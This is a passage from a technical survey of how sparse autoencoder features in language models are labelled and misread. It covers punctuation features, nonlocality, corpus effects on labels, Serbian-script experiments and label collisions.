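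In Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in a control made of sentences from unrelated documents. An ordinary autoencoder may show no activity on these later tokens, in which case the explainer never receives them. However, when Luo and colleagues trained an autoencoder that learns how long each feature persists, only a small minority of features were long-lived. If ordinary features are similar, an explainer can describe most of them fairly well from their peak activations.

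### Why training rewards surface detail

The argument for genuine surface features starts from the training objective. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* includes a simplified mathematical model of how a sparsity penalty can favour a fixed cue over a varied idea. In that paper's model, an activation has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait" in a piece of reasoning, that has strength $a$ and always points in the same direction $v_1$. The second part is everything that changes when someone rewords the same idea. It has total strength $b$, spread randomly over $m$ other directions.

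The penalty $\lambda$ has the effect of subtracting $\lambda/2$ from the size of each coordinate and setting anything smaller to zero. Even if the dictionary contains exactly the right directions, the expected share of the varied part's energy (its squared length) that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$, so that the cue and the varied part start equally strong, and let $\lambda = 0.2$. The sparse code shrinks the cue only from 1 to 0.9. If the varied part covers 100 directions, each of its coordinates is typically about 0.1, which is no larger than the amount subtracted, and at most 48% of the varied part's energy remains. With 900 directions, each coordinate is about 0.03 and at most 0.3% of the energy remains.

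A comma is a fixed cue, while an apology can take hundreds of forms. Under the model, this difference is a possible reason why the comma is more likely to get its own feature. The model omits how autoencoders learn their directions, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in practice.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that so many labels describe punctuation or syntax because autoencoders treat each token as unrelated to its neighbours. The subject of a text usually stays the same from one word to the next, while grammar changes constantly, and the usual training objective does not use this difference. As evidence, Bhalla and colleagues searched the labels of one public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and listed about 60 features for the word "the".

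That list is weaker evidence than it looks. The search relied on labels, so it would also have found any feature that peaks on "the" but represents something else. The feature numbers run past 32,000, so the listed features make up only about one in 500, a small share for the most common word in English.

Their probing experiment is more convincing because it doesn't use labels. They built a new kind of autoencoder in which a fifth of the features are also trained to have similar activity on neighbouring tokens and different activity on tokens from other texts. They then trained probes on feature activations from exam questions to predict the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech.

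The temporal autoencoder did clearly better than ordinary ones on the subject and the question, and about as well on part of speech. All the autoencoders took activations from the same model, so those activations contained the information about subjects, but it was harder to read from the ordinary autoencoders' features.

But the usual scores don't show this difference, because they measure a label's accuracy regardless of the kind of feature it describes. On Gemma 2 2B, labels for the temporal autoencoder and two ordinary designs all had an average score of 0.83.

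### Training on whole passages

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided text into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, averaged Qwen3.5-9B's activations over each chunk, and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the average. For comparison, they trained token-level autoencoders on the same layer, with the same billion tokens and the same number of features.

They then drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. For each feature, a language model read ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different document, without being shown which autoencoder the feature came from. A feature passed if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule alone explained the pattern. Of the ordinary token-level features, 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% of the chunk-level ones.

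Not all of the other 82.8% of token-level features respond to punctuation. Some failed because the judge found no rule that covered six of the ten passages. Others failed because they had a surface rule, which the instructions define broadly to include exact words, fixed phrases, names of people and places, standard legal or website text, and the spelling of programming commands. A feature that is active only on the words "Golden Gate Bridge" might therefore fail, even though a researcher could find it very useful for measuring how often a text mentions the bridge.

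Wang and colleagues also trained a temporal autoencoder, and only 16.8% of its features passed. This rate comes from a random sample of all its features, four fifths of which are trained without the extra task. A probe can use just the few most useful features, so the low pass rate doesn't contradict the probing results.

Part of the advantage of chunk-level training comes from averaging. Nearly every chunk contains commas and the word "the", so a feature for either would do little to distinguish one chunk from another. This supports the idea that the training target determines how many surface features a dictionary contains, but it doesn't show that any particular punctuation label on a token-level feature is correct. Averaging also prevents a chunk-level feature from showing which word in the chunk activated it.

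These results suggest that most punctuation labels describe genuine surface features, while a minority belong to features like feature B. This is a judgement about what is likely, because none of these studies tested each label in a sample of punctuation labels by changing the sentence or the mark.

### Grammar spread over groups of features

Even when a feature does respond to grammar, its label may be an overstatement. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) used about 250,000 English words with known parts of speech, such as noun, verb or conjunction, to train a probe for each category on the features of Llama 3 8B. The probes worked well for most categories, and best for punctuation and for small, fixed classes of words such as pronouns.

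But the categories did not match single features. For each category, Bondielli and colleagues counted how many of the most relevant features they needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the category's words. They usually needed several, the number varied greatly between categories, and related categories shared some features. A feature labelled "conjunctions" may therefore respond to only some conjunctions, and also to a few words of another kind.

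A group of features labelled "conjunctions" may therefore cover the category better than any one of them does, so in this case the theme could be more accurate than the individual labels. However, the study used a single layer close to the model's output, and earlier layers may represent grammar differently.

### Measuring how much context a feature uses

A researcher with thousands of punctuation labels needs a faster way to find features like B than changing sentences by hand. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes a measure that uses neither labels nor a language-model judge. It measures how many of the tokens up to the peak influence the feature's activation there.

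The calculation starts from a token $T$ on which the feature is active. For each token $t$ up to and including $T$, it measures how much the activation $z$ would respond to a very small change in that token's input vector $x_t$:

$$J(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z(T)}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert_2^2$$

Dividing each $J(t)$ by their sum gives shares $p(t)$ that add up to 1. Feature nonlocality is the entropy of these shares, in bits:

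$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

A feature with a nonlocality of $H$ has its influence spread about as widely as if $2^H$ tokens shared it equally, so a nonlocality of zero means that a single token has all the influence.

Here is the calculation for two features like A and B on the full stop of "I am so sorry." The values of $J$ are invented and add up to 16 in each row.

| | I | am | so | sorry | . | Nonlocality |
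|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 0.34 bits |
| Feature B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.88 bits |

For B, the shares are 1/16, 1/16, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, so the entropy is 4/16 + 4/16 + 3/8 + 1/2 + 2/4 = 1.875 bits. This is equivalent to between three and four equally important tokens, compared with little more than one for A. Both features peak on the same full stop, but the measure shows that B depends on the words before it.

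Lin and colleagues averaged nonlocality over 32 strong activations per feature and used up to 128 tokens of context, so the maximum was 7 bits. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" had a nonlocality of 0.98 bits, equivalent to about two tokens, while a feature for conditional and uncertain language had 5.09 bits, equivalent to about 34 tokens.

A reader could not have inferred this from the label alone. Another feature, labelled "conditional statements and expressions of uncertainty", has a nonlocality of 3.20. A third, labelled "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", has a nonlocality of only 1.44, equivalent to fewer than three tokens. It may respond to little more than a word such as "if", although its label sounds just as abstract as the others.

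Lin and colleagues checked the measure on features of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They sorted the features into word-driven ones, which activate when a few typical words are added to unrelated text, and context-dependent ones, which don't. In a random pair with one of each, the context-dependent feature has the higher nonlocality 73–84% of the time, depending on the layer and dictionary, compared with 50% by chance.

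Nonlocality is good enough for finding candidates, but too weak to classify individual features. In the most successful comparison, the two kinds of feature averaged 4.71 and 4.19 bits, so many features must lie on the wrong side of any cut-off. The correlation between nonlocality and how well features survive a paraphrase was only 0.27. Nonlocality also tends to rise with depth up to the middle layers and depends on how much context the calculation includes, so comparisons between features are reliable only within one layer and at the same context length.

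The ranking of features was fairly stable when Lin and colleagues switched between encyclopedia articles, maths problems and program code. The average rank correlations were 0.72 to 0.88 in Gemma 2 2B, depending on the layer, but only 0.40 to 0.61 in Llama 3 8B, partly because the measurements were noisier.

The formula also ignores distance, because entropy measures only how widely the influence is spread. A feature that peaks on a full stop but depends entirely on the word "sorry" six tokens earlier would have a nonlocality of zero, the same as a feature for full stops. A low value is therefore not enough to confirm a punctuation label. The individual shares, which the calculation already produces, would show the difference.

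### Labels that sound deeper than the feature

The opposite error is to give a label about meaning to a feature that responds to surface patterns in the text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests for this error in features that researchers might call reasoning features because they are much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the study took the 100 features with the largest difference in activity.

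The first test inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This noticeably raised the activations of 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 combinations the paper reports in most detail, 23–66% of features showed a large effect.

The second test covered 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern that might activate each feature, wrote texts with that pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts that had activated the feature. It searched for counterexamples for up to ten rounds. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

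This standard is very demanding. Tian and colleagues found that even features with high-scoring labels can stay inactive on text much like their own examples, so some failures on paraphrases may have little to do with reasoning. The models could also represent reasoning across many features. But the result does show that a large difference in activity between two collections of text is weak evidence for an abstract label. In the chatbot example, features selected by such a difference might follow a stock phrase that the new version uses more often.

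Wang and colleagues ran a related test on backtracking, in which a writer revises a plan after meeting an obstacle. They removed cue words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan. The best chunk-level feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the best features of both token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. The researchers had set the thresholds so that up to 5% of unrelated documents would count as detections, so the token-level features did no better than chance. The test put these features at a disadvantage because the rewriting removed the words that had activated them, but many backtracking passages in new text will also lack those words.

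### What to do with the punctuation features

Deleting all features with punctuation labels is quickest, and reasonable if the aim is only a readable list of subjects. But it removes features like B along with features like A. In the chatbot example, it could remove one of the best signs that the new version apologises more.

Features that really do track surface patterns in text can still matter. Bhalla and colleagues compared the chatbot replies that people had chosen and rejected in a public dataset about harmlessness. Some features that were more active on rejected replies had labels about crime or violence. Others, with labels such as "transition words and phrases" and "quotes and speech", reflected length, although they had looked like noise. Rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. Without these features, the researchers could have missed that people's choices partly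 followed length.

Lin and colleagues found a more extreme case in a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. An earlier method had selected 25 features because their activity on harmful requests changed when the requests were disguised. Of these, 21 had zero nonlocality because they were active almost only on the first token of the prompt. Labelling the group "recognising harmful intent" would therefore be misleading, even though the selection method suggests that label.

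Changing just those 21 features raised the rate of successful defence against a new kind of disguise from 51% to 91%, while changing the other four left it at 50%. A random change of the same size as the change to the 21 features raised the rate to 63%, so part of the gain did not depend on what the features represent. Still, deleting the surface features first would have removed the ones that worked, and the obvious theme would have been a misleading explanation of why they worked.

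Keeping everything in one large punctuation theme avoids these losses but makes the theme nearly useless for counting, because almost every reply contains a full stop. Suppose feature A is active in every reply, while feature B is active in 150 of 1,000 old replies and 400 of 1,000 new ones. The number of replies with at least one active punctuation feature is 1,000 in both sets, so the theme's count doesn't show the increase in B.

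Relabelling is the best option for features that affect the conclusion, which are usually few. In the chatbot example, only three of them have punctuation labels. For each one, the researcher could give the explainer whole replies instead of short windows, along with replies in which the same mark did not activate the feature. They could then test the new label by changing the sentence and the mark separately. For a larger set, they could use nonlocality to help decide which features to check first.

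Some features will still have no label that holds across texts, as with the pair that responded to a casino in one passage and healthcare in another. A researcher can report that such a feature's activity changed, but should leave the feature out of any named theme.

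## How the choice of text shapes a label

An explainer writes a feature's label from examples in one body of text, and researchers often use that label to study another. When they group features into themes by label, they assume that the labels still hold in the second text. A label may not, even if it fits every example the explainer received.

### Three bodies of text

The training corpus, from which the autoencoder learned its features, matters as well as the labelling corpus and the study corpus. An autoencoder trained without court documents may have no feature for court procedure. Similarly, a label can only describe uses of a feature that occur in the labelling corpus.

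The same corpus can be used to train a dictionary and to label its features. Paulo and colleagues did both with RedPajama for Llama 3.1 8B. They also used it to label dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, although those had been trained on text closer to the Pile. A company that applied either set of labels to its chatbot's replies would be using them on text that was used for neither training nor labeling.

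Suppose a feature is active on instructions that people must follow in a fixed order, including recipes, laboratory protocols and court procedure. The table shows the label an explainer might write from each of three specialised labelling corpora.

| Labelling corpus | Typical example | Label | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery websites | Beat the eggs, then fold in the flour. | cooking instructions | Food |
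| Biology papers | Add the buffer, then incubate for ten minutes. | laboratory procedures | Science |
| Court rules | File the motion, then serve the other party. | steps in a court case | Law |

Each label fits its examples and would probably score well on further text from the same corpus. But a researcher who sorted features by label would put this feature under food, science or law, depending on which labels they had downloaded.

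Even with a mixed corpus, an explainer may receive few or no examples of the rarer kinds of text that activate a feature. Suppose 90% of the passages that activate the feature are recipes, 8% are laboratory protocols and 2% are court rules. An explainer that receives 40 of these passages at random will get about 36 recipes, three protocols and one court rule, with a 45% chance of getting no court rules at all. It may treat the few passages that aren't recipes as noise. If the feature is most active on recipes, the 40 passages that activate it most strongly could all be recipes.

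Suppose the new version of the chatbot gives more instructions for returning a parcel, and the feature's activity rises. A researcher who sees the label "cooking instructions" will suspect a mistake, because the company doesn't sell food. The label "steps in a court case" is more likely to mislead because it is believable, and the researcher might report that the chatbot has started to discuss legal action with customers.

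### One neuron with three descriptions

Researchers had encountered this problem before sparse autoencoders were widely used on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model. They ran 624,712 sentences through it and recorded the final-layer vector at a marker that BERT adds to the start of each input. They treated each of the vector's 768 numbers as the activation of a neuron on the whole sentence.

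The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. On the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on sentences asking what a song means. On the question-answering passages, its strongest examples began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, its strongest examples described people taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who used only one of these corpora could have confidently described the neuron and missed the other patterns.

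To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, some contained random sentences, and others contained the sentences that ranked highest along a random direction in the same 768-dimensional space. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them.

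| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four corpora. They also found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a clear pattern in the top examples was no evidence that a neuron had a special meaning.

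Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple linear classifier could tell the corpora apart with high accuracy. The strongest examples in any direction therefore come from a different region for each corpus. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours, so they may share a subject that is unrelated to the direction. Third, the annotators differed greatly in how readily they found patterns, ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

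Some associations held across corpora, but most of those found in one corpus did not hold in all four. The researchers sorted each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a common word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. In any single corpus, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four corpora, though this is still far above the near-zero rate expected by chance.

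These results probably exaggerate the problem for sparse autoencoder features. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so ten sentences will rank highest for it in any corpus, even if none are relevant. A feature is inactive on most text and may never be active in an unsuitable corpus. But the problem remains for a feature with several uses, like the one for ordered instructions. The standard explainer prompt also requires a label for every feature, which makes the explainer at least as likely to find patterns as the annotator who found them most readily.

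Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any description on several datasets. Shi and colleagues point out that such a test can rule out a description that holds for only one corpus, but does not show whether the model uses the direction. Ruling out such descriptions may be enough for a claim about the themes of a text.

### The Pile and RedPajama

The labelling corpus also determines which features get a label. Paulo and colleagues counted the rarely active features in the Gemma 2 9B dictionary, which has about 131,000 features, on both RedPajama and the uncopyrighted version of the Pile. The shares of rarely active features are averages per layer, based on passages of 256 tokens.

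| Corpus | Never active | Active no more than about 200 times, including never |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 15% | 30% |
| The Pile | 1% | 15% |

In a dictionary of this size, nearly 20,000 features would get no label from RedPajama, compared with about 1,300 from the Pile. Some of the unlabelled features could well be active in a study corpus. A researcher who kept only labelled features would leave them out without knowing what they respond to.

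In a smaller dictionary for the same model, with about 16,000 features, only about 10% of features were active fewer than 200 times on RedPajama. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary learned more features specific to its training data. If so, larger dictionaries need a labelling corpus more similar to the training corpus.

For features that were active often enough to test, the choice of corpus hardly affected the median scores. The median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama and 0.76 with the Pile, and the embedding scores were 0.67 and 0.69. Individual scores may have changed much more, as van der Ben and colleagues found when they switched corpora.

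Two different labels for the same feature can also get equal scores. "Cooking instructions" and "laboratory procedures" could each score 0.9 on text from its own corpus. To find out whether a label depends on the corpus, researchers would have to compare the wording of the two labels or test each one on the other corpus.

### The same sentence in two scripts

Karne kept the labels fixed and changed the text. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other. The two versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order, so a feature that responds only to meaning should respond the same way to both.

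The experiment used 300 sentences from a translation benchmark, drawn from news, educational books and travel guides. Each sentence had one English, one Russian and two Serbian versions. A language model wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, with dictionaries of 16,384 features.

Karne first used the Jaccard index to measure how much the sets of active features overlapped between different versions of a sentence. The average overlap was 0.73 when only the Serbian script changed, 0.63 when the English was paraphrased, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore respond to something that stays the same when the language, script and wording change.

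The test of labels used only features of this kind. To qualify, a feature had to be active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. A language model then read the feature's Neuronpedia label and removed it if the label described spelling, a particular token or a language instead of a subject. This left between 1,072 and 2,236 pairs of a feature and a sentence in each of four layers. For each new version of the sentence, the miss rate is

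$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the feature is inactive on the new version}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A label such as "political leaders" implies that the feature should stay active when a sentence about a political leader is paraphrased or translated. The table gives the miss rates in percent.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian average |
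|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 21.0 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 21.5 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 24.1 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 30.1 |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian text about four times as often as an English paraphrase. They also missed Serbian in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as Serbian in Latin script, although the two rates were almost equal at layer 16. The gap between scripts appeared in every topic category. Paraphrasing the Serbian changed the miss rates by only one to three percentage points. Smaller Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern. At the last layer tested in the 1B model, the miss rate was 5.9% for English paraphrases and 53.8% for Serbian.

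The comparison between English and Serbian is somewhat biased against Serbian. Karne selected the features because they were active on the English and Russian versions, and the other English and Russian texts are rewordings of those. The true gap between languages may therefore be smaller. The comparison between scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither Serbian version to select features.

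The test also checked only the last token of each sentence, which is usually a punctuation mark. A feature for athletes might be active on the Serbian word for "skier" and inactive by the full stop, and the test would count that as a miss. The miss rates therefore overestimate how often a feature is inactive throughout a sentence. It is less clear why checking only the last token would affect Cyrillic more than Latin, since the word order is the same. Cyrillic text splits into more tokens, about 2.3 per word against 2.0 for Latin, but differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts.

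Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in the model's training data. English accounts for 40–45% of pages in a large public crawl of the web, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and most Serbian online is in Latin script. Miss rates averaged across layers rise in the same order. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the training data was not varied.

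Differences of this size could easily mislead a researcher. Suppose the chatbot apologises in 400 of 1,000 replies in English and 400 of 1,000 in Serbian Cyrillic. If an apology feature had the miss rates from layer 53, it would be active in about 371 of the English apologies and 262 of the Serbian ones. The researcher would report that the chatbot is less polite to Serbian customers. If the new version of the chatbot had more Serbian customers than the old one, it could seem less polite for the same reason.

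### Whether the label or the feature is at fault

Karne repeated the experiment with labels from a different explainer. At layer 53, the ratio between the miss rates for Cyrillic and Latin was 1.35 with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.36 with labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Karne takes this as a sign that the problem is in the features.

The agreement is less informative than it looks because the miss rate barely depends on the labels. The calculation used the labels only to remove features that did not seem to be about a subject, and skipping that step gave similar ratios. Replacing every remaining label with a random subject would not change the miss rates. The miss rates are good evidence that the features behave differently across languages and scripts, but they don't show whether the labels were right.

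Karne's manual check of 60 misses, 15 from each layer, comes closer to answering that. For each miss, Karne checked whether the label described the feature's top-activating examples and whether the label's subject was present in the sentence that the feature had missed.

| | Yes | Yes or partly |
|---|---|---|
| The label fits the top-activating examples | 83% | 92% |
| The label's subject is present in the missed sentence | 42% | 58% |

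Nearly all the labels passed the check a Neuronpedia visitor is likely to make. But in 42% of the misses, the label's subject wasn't in the sentence, and the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for some other reason. For example, one feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators who did not know what a group of prisoners wanted. Such labels are incomplete, and an explainer given more varied examples might have written better ones.

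In the other 58%, the feature was inactive even though the subject was at least partly present. For example, a feature labelled "musical instruments" was inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about moving a bow across the strings. Here the label may be as good as a short description can be. A better explainer could only add a restriction, such as "musical instruments, less reliably in Serbian Cyrillic", and only if it were given Serbian examples.

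If the 58% also applied to layer 53 as a whole, about 17 of the 30 percentage points in its Serbian miss rate would come from features failing to cover their subjects, and the other 13 from incomplete labels. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and Karne judged all 60 cases alone while knowing the layer and script.

When a feature fails to activate, that also doesn't show that the model no longer represents the subject, since a more general feature may become active in its place, as Karne notes. Counting a single feature will give the wrong number in any case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A new label can correct an incomplete description, but if the feature misses some of the relevant text, the researcher needs either to include other features that cover it or to estimate the miss rate separately for each language.

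### Relabelling on the study corpus

One remedy is to write new labels from the text under study. Carlson (2025) does this for answers to open-ended survey questions in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*. Carlson argues that ready-made labels are usually poor on new kinds of data because they come from different text, often a large and poorly documented part of the internet.

The method labels features last. A program records whether each feature is active anywhere in each answer, then tests every feature for a difference between two groups of people, correcting for the thousands of tests. The explainer labels only the features that differ, using the ten answers on which each is most active, with the most active tokens marked. In one application, households explained why prices had risen in 2021 and 2022, and some had read an expert's account the day before. Of 5,420 features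 active in the answers, 162 differed between the groups and needed a label.

This order keeps the cost low. Carlson reports that an analysis takes about an hour on one rented graphics processor and that the calls to the explainer cost only cents. The order also prevents the labels from influencing which features the researcher selects. In a small study corpus, however, a feature may be active in only, say, eight answers, and the explainer may need all of them, which leaves none for testing the label.

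Carlson sets aside 10–20% of the answers for a detection test and scores each feature by the share of correct predictions. Carlson counts a feature as well interpreted if it scores above 0.75, a threshold based on the median detection score that Paulo and colleagues reported for Claude.

That threshold means much less in Carlson's test. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so a label that fits nothing would score 0.5. Carlson's held-out answers contain active and inactive cases in their natural proportions, so if a feature is active in 10% of answers, a label that fits none of them is right 90% of the time and passes easily. Carlson also gives formulas for precision and recall, which would reveal such a label, but the applications rely on accuracy.

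### How relabelling imports a bias

Relabelling can also make a label too narrow, because some subjects may be overrepresented in the study corpus. If 95% of the chatbot's apologies concern late parcels, the ten strongest examples of an apology feature may all mention them, and the explainer may label the feature "late deliveries". The researcher would then report that the new version discusses late deliveries more often, when in fact it apologises more often.

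Testing the label on held-out replies would not reveal the mistake, because late parcels and apologies occur together in those replies too. The wrong label would therefore predict the feature's activity almost as well as the right one. Held-out text can expose a label that fits only the ten examples, but not one that relies on a correlation found throughout the corpus.

One of Carlson's labels may be narrower than the feature it describes. In an experiment about a campaign against defunding the police, participants explained why another person had joined. Some had read a post in which that person mentioned reading an article before joining. One feature was 14.8 percentage points more common in this group, and the explainer labelled it "references to the Washington Post as a cited source". The feature could be that specific, but it seems more likely that it responds to newspapers as sources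 in general and that the participants mostly mentioned one newspaper.

This hardly matters for Carlson's purpose, since the label still describes what those participants wrote, but it would matter to someone who reused the label on other text or took it as evidence about the model's own concepts. Relabelling also makes studies harder to compare, because the same feature can have a different name in each.

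### Labels from more than one corpus

Mixing several kinds of text in the labelling corpus keeps the labels from depending on any one kind. Karne proposes drawing the top-activating examples from several languages, or flagging features that behave differently on equivalent texts, but tests neither idea.

A researcher would need to set a quota of examples for each source. If they pooled the text and took the 40 strongest examples, all 40 could come from the source with the highest activations. Taking ten from each of four sources would prevent this. For the feature that is active on ordered instructions, an explainer shown equal numbers of recipes, protocols, court rules and chatbot replies would have a good chance of finding what they share.

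However, varied examples can produce a vague label. When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer examples from the whole activation range, it labelled a food feature as being about prepositions and articles. A wide mixture of sources could have the same effect. Equal quotas also hide how common each use is. If 99% of a feature's activity is on recipes, "cooking instructions" might be more useful to most readers than "steps in a fixed order".

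Another option is to write two labels for the same feature, one from general text and one from the study corpus, and test each label on both kinds of text. The table shows invented detection scores for the apology feature, from tests with equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

| Label | Written from | Score on web text | Score on chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| apologies | Web text | 0.85 | 0.84 |
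| late deliveries | Chatbot replies | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The first label is the better choice because it works almost equally well on the replies and on web text. The second scores slightly higher on the replies, so a researcher who tested only on those would choose it, but its score on web text shows that it describes the chatbot's usual reason for apologising and not the feature in general. The researcher could confirm this by writing an apology for a billing mistake and a late-delivery notice that doesn't apologise, then checking which one activates the feature.

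A label may describe a feature well on only one kind of text. If "cooking instructions" scored 0.9 on web text and 0.5 on the replies, while a label about return instructions scored 0.5 on web text and 0.9 on the replies, neither would be a good general description. The researcher could use the second label for a claim about the replies, as long as they stated which text it came from, or ask the explainer for a broader label using both sets of examples.

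At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimate, writing two labels for each of 100 features would cost about four cents, and testing every label on both corpora would cost less than three dollars. Running the model over a second corpus and reading the cases where the labels disagree would take more time and money. Researchers could do this for the features behind a reported finding, but few could read every disagreement in a dictionary of a million features.

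## Whether similar labels mean similar features

Grouping features by label can produce misleading themes even when the labels are accurate. Features with the same label may respond to different text, and closely related features may have labels with nothing in common.

### One label for several features

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls it descriptive collision when several features have the same label. The labels may all be correct. If four features are each active on a different kind of apology, "apologies" accurately describes all four, but a reader who has only the label can't tell which feature it belongs to.

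McCann measures, in bits, how far a label narrows down the choice of feature. Each bit halves the number of possible features.

| Label | Features with this label | Bits still needed to identify the feature |
|---|---|---|
| apologies | 4 | 2 |
| prices | 2 | 1 |
| full stops | 2 | 1 |

Identifying one feature out of eight takes 3 bits. A feature picked at random has the label "apologies" half the time, which leaves 2 bits to find. The rest of the time it has one of the other labels, which leaves 1 bit. On average 1.5 bits are missing, so the labels provide 1.5 of the 3 bits. In general, if $N$ features have labels and $n_a$ of them have the label $a$, the labels provide

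$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

McCann applied this formula to 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had labelled by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. These features had 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with another feature. The labels provided 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice between about seven equally likely features. The percentages may be slightly off, because McCann's counts for the two models add up to 747 rather than 722, and the one duplicate mentioned doesn't explain the difference.

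The table lists some of the most common labels. A site is a combination of a layer and a component, such as the residual stream. McCann's text describes the 18 sites for "plural nouns" as 18 layers.

| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
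| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 |

According to the annotator's notes, some features labelled "plural nouns" were active in algebra, some in scientific text and some in several languages. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had a qualification such as "mostly" or "except" in those notes. A researcher who downloaded only the labels would not see these qualifications.

Counting identical labels also misses some collisions. The three labels about plural verbs mean nearly the same thing and cover 41 features, but McCann's method counts the labels as different.

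### Why detection scores miss collisions

A detection test compares one feature's activating snippets with random ones and involves no other features. Suppose feature A is active when the chatbot apologises for the company's mistakes, and feature B is active when it sympathises with a customer, as in "I'm sorry to hear that". Both are labelled "expressions of regret". Since random snippets seldom express regret, the label could score 0.95 for each feature.

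McCann proves the narrower result that two features must get the same detection score if they have the same label and are active on exactly the same test snippets. This follows immediately, because the score depends only on the label and on which snippets activate the feature. The example of A and B is more worrying, because those features are active on different text and the difference doesn't show in their scores.

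McCann's proposed remedy is a discrimination score, which tests whether a label distinguishes its feature from similar ones. For a feature $f$ with label $z$, the researcher first finds the $k$ features whose activity overlaps most with that of $f$, as measured by the Jaccard index. For each such neighbour $g$, they collect texts $t^{+}$ that activate $f$ but not $g$, and texts $t^{-}$ that activate $g$ but not $f$. A scorer reads the label and estimates the probability $J$ that each text activates $f$. The score is

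$$S(f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} P\big(J(t^{+}, z) > J(t^{-}, z)\big)$$

For A, one pair might be "We apologise for charging you twice" and "I'm sorry to hear about your accident". The label "expressions of regret" fits both sentences, so the scorer can only guess, and the score will be about 0.5. The label "apologies for the company's own mistakes" fits only the first sentence, so it should score close to 1.

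With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test takes 64 judgements per feature. McCann has not yet tried it on real labels. The result will depend on how the researcher chooses the neighbours, and a low score is hard to interpret if two features are near-duplicates, since no short label could distinguish them.

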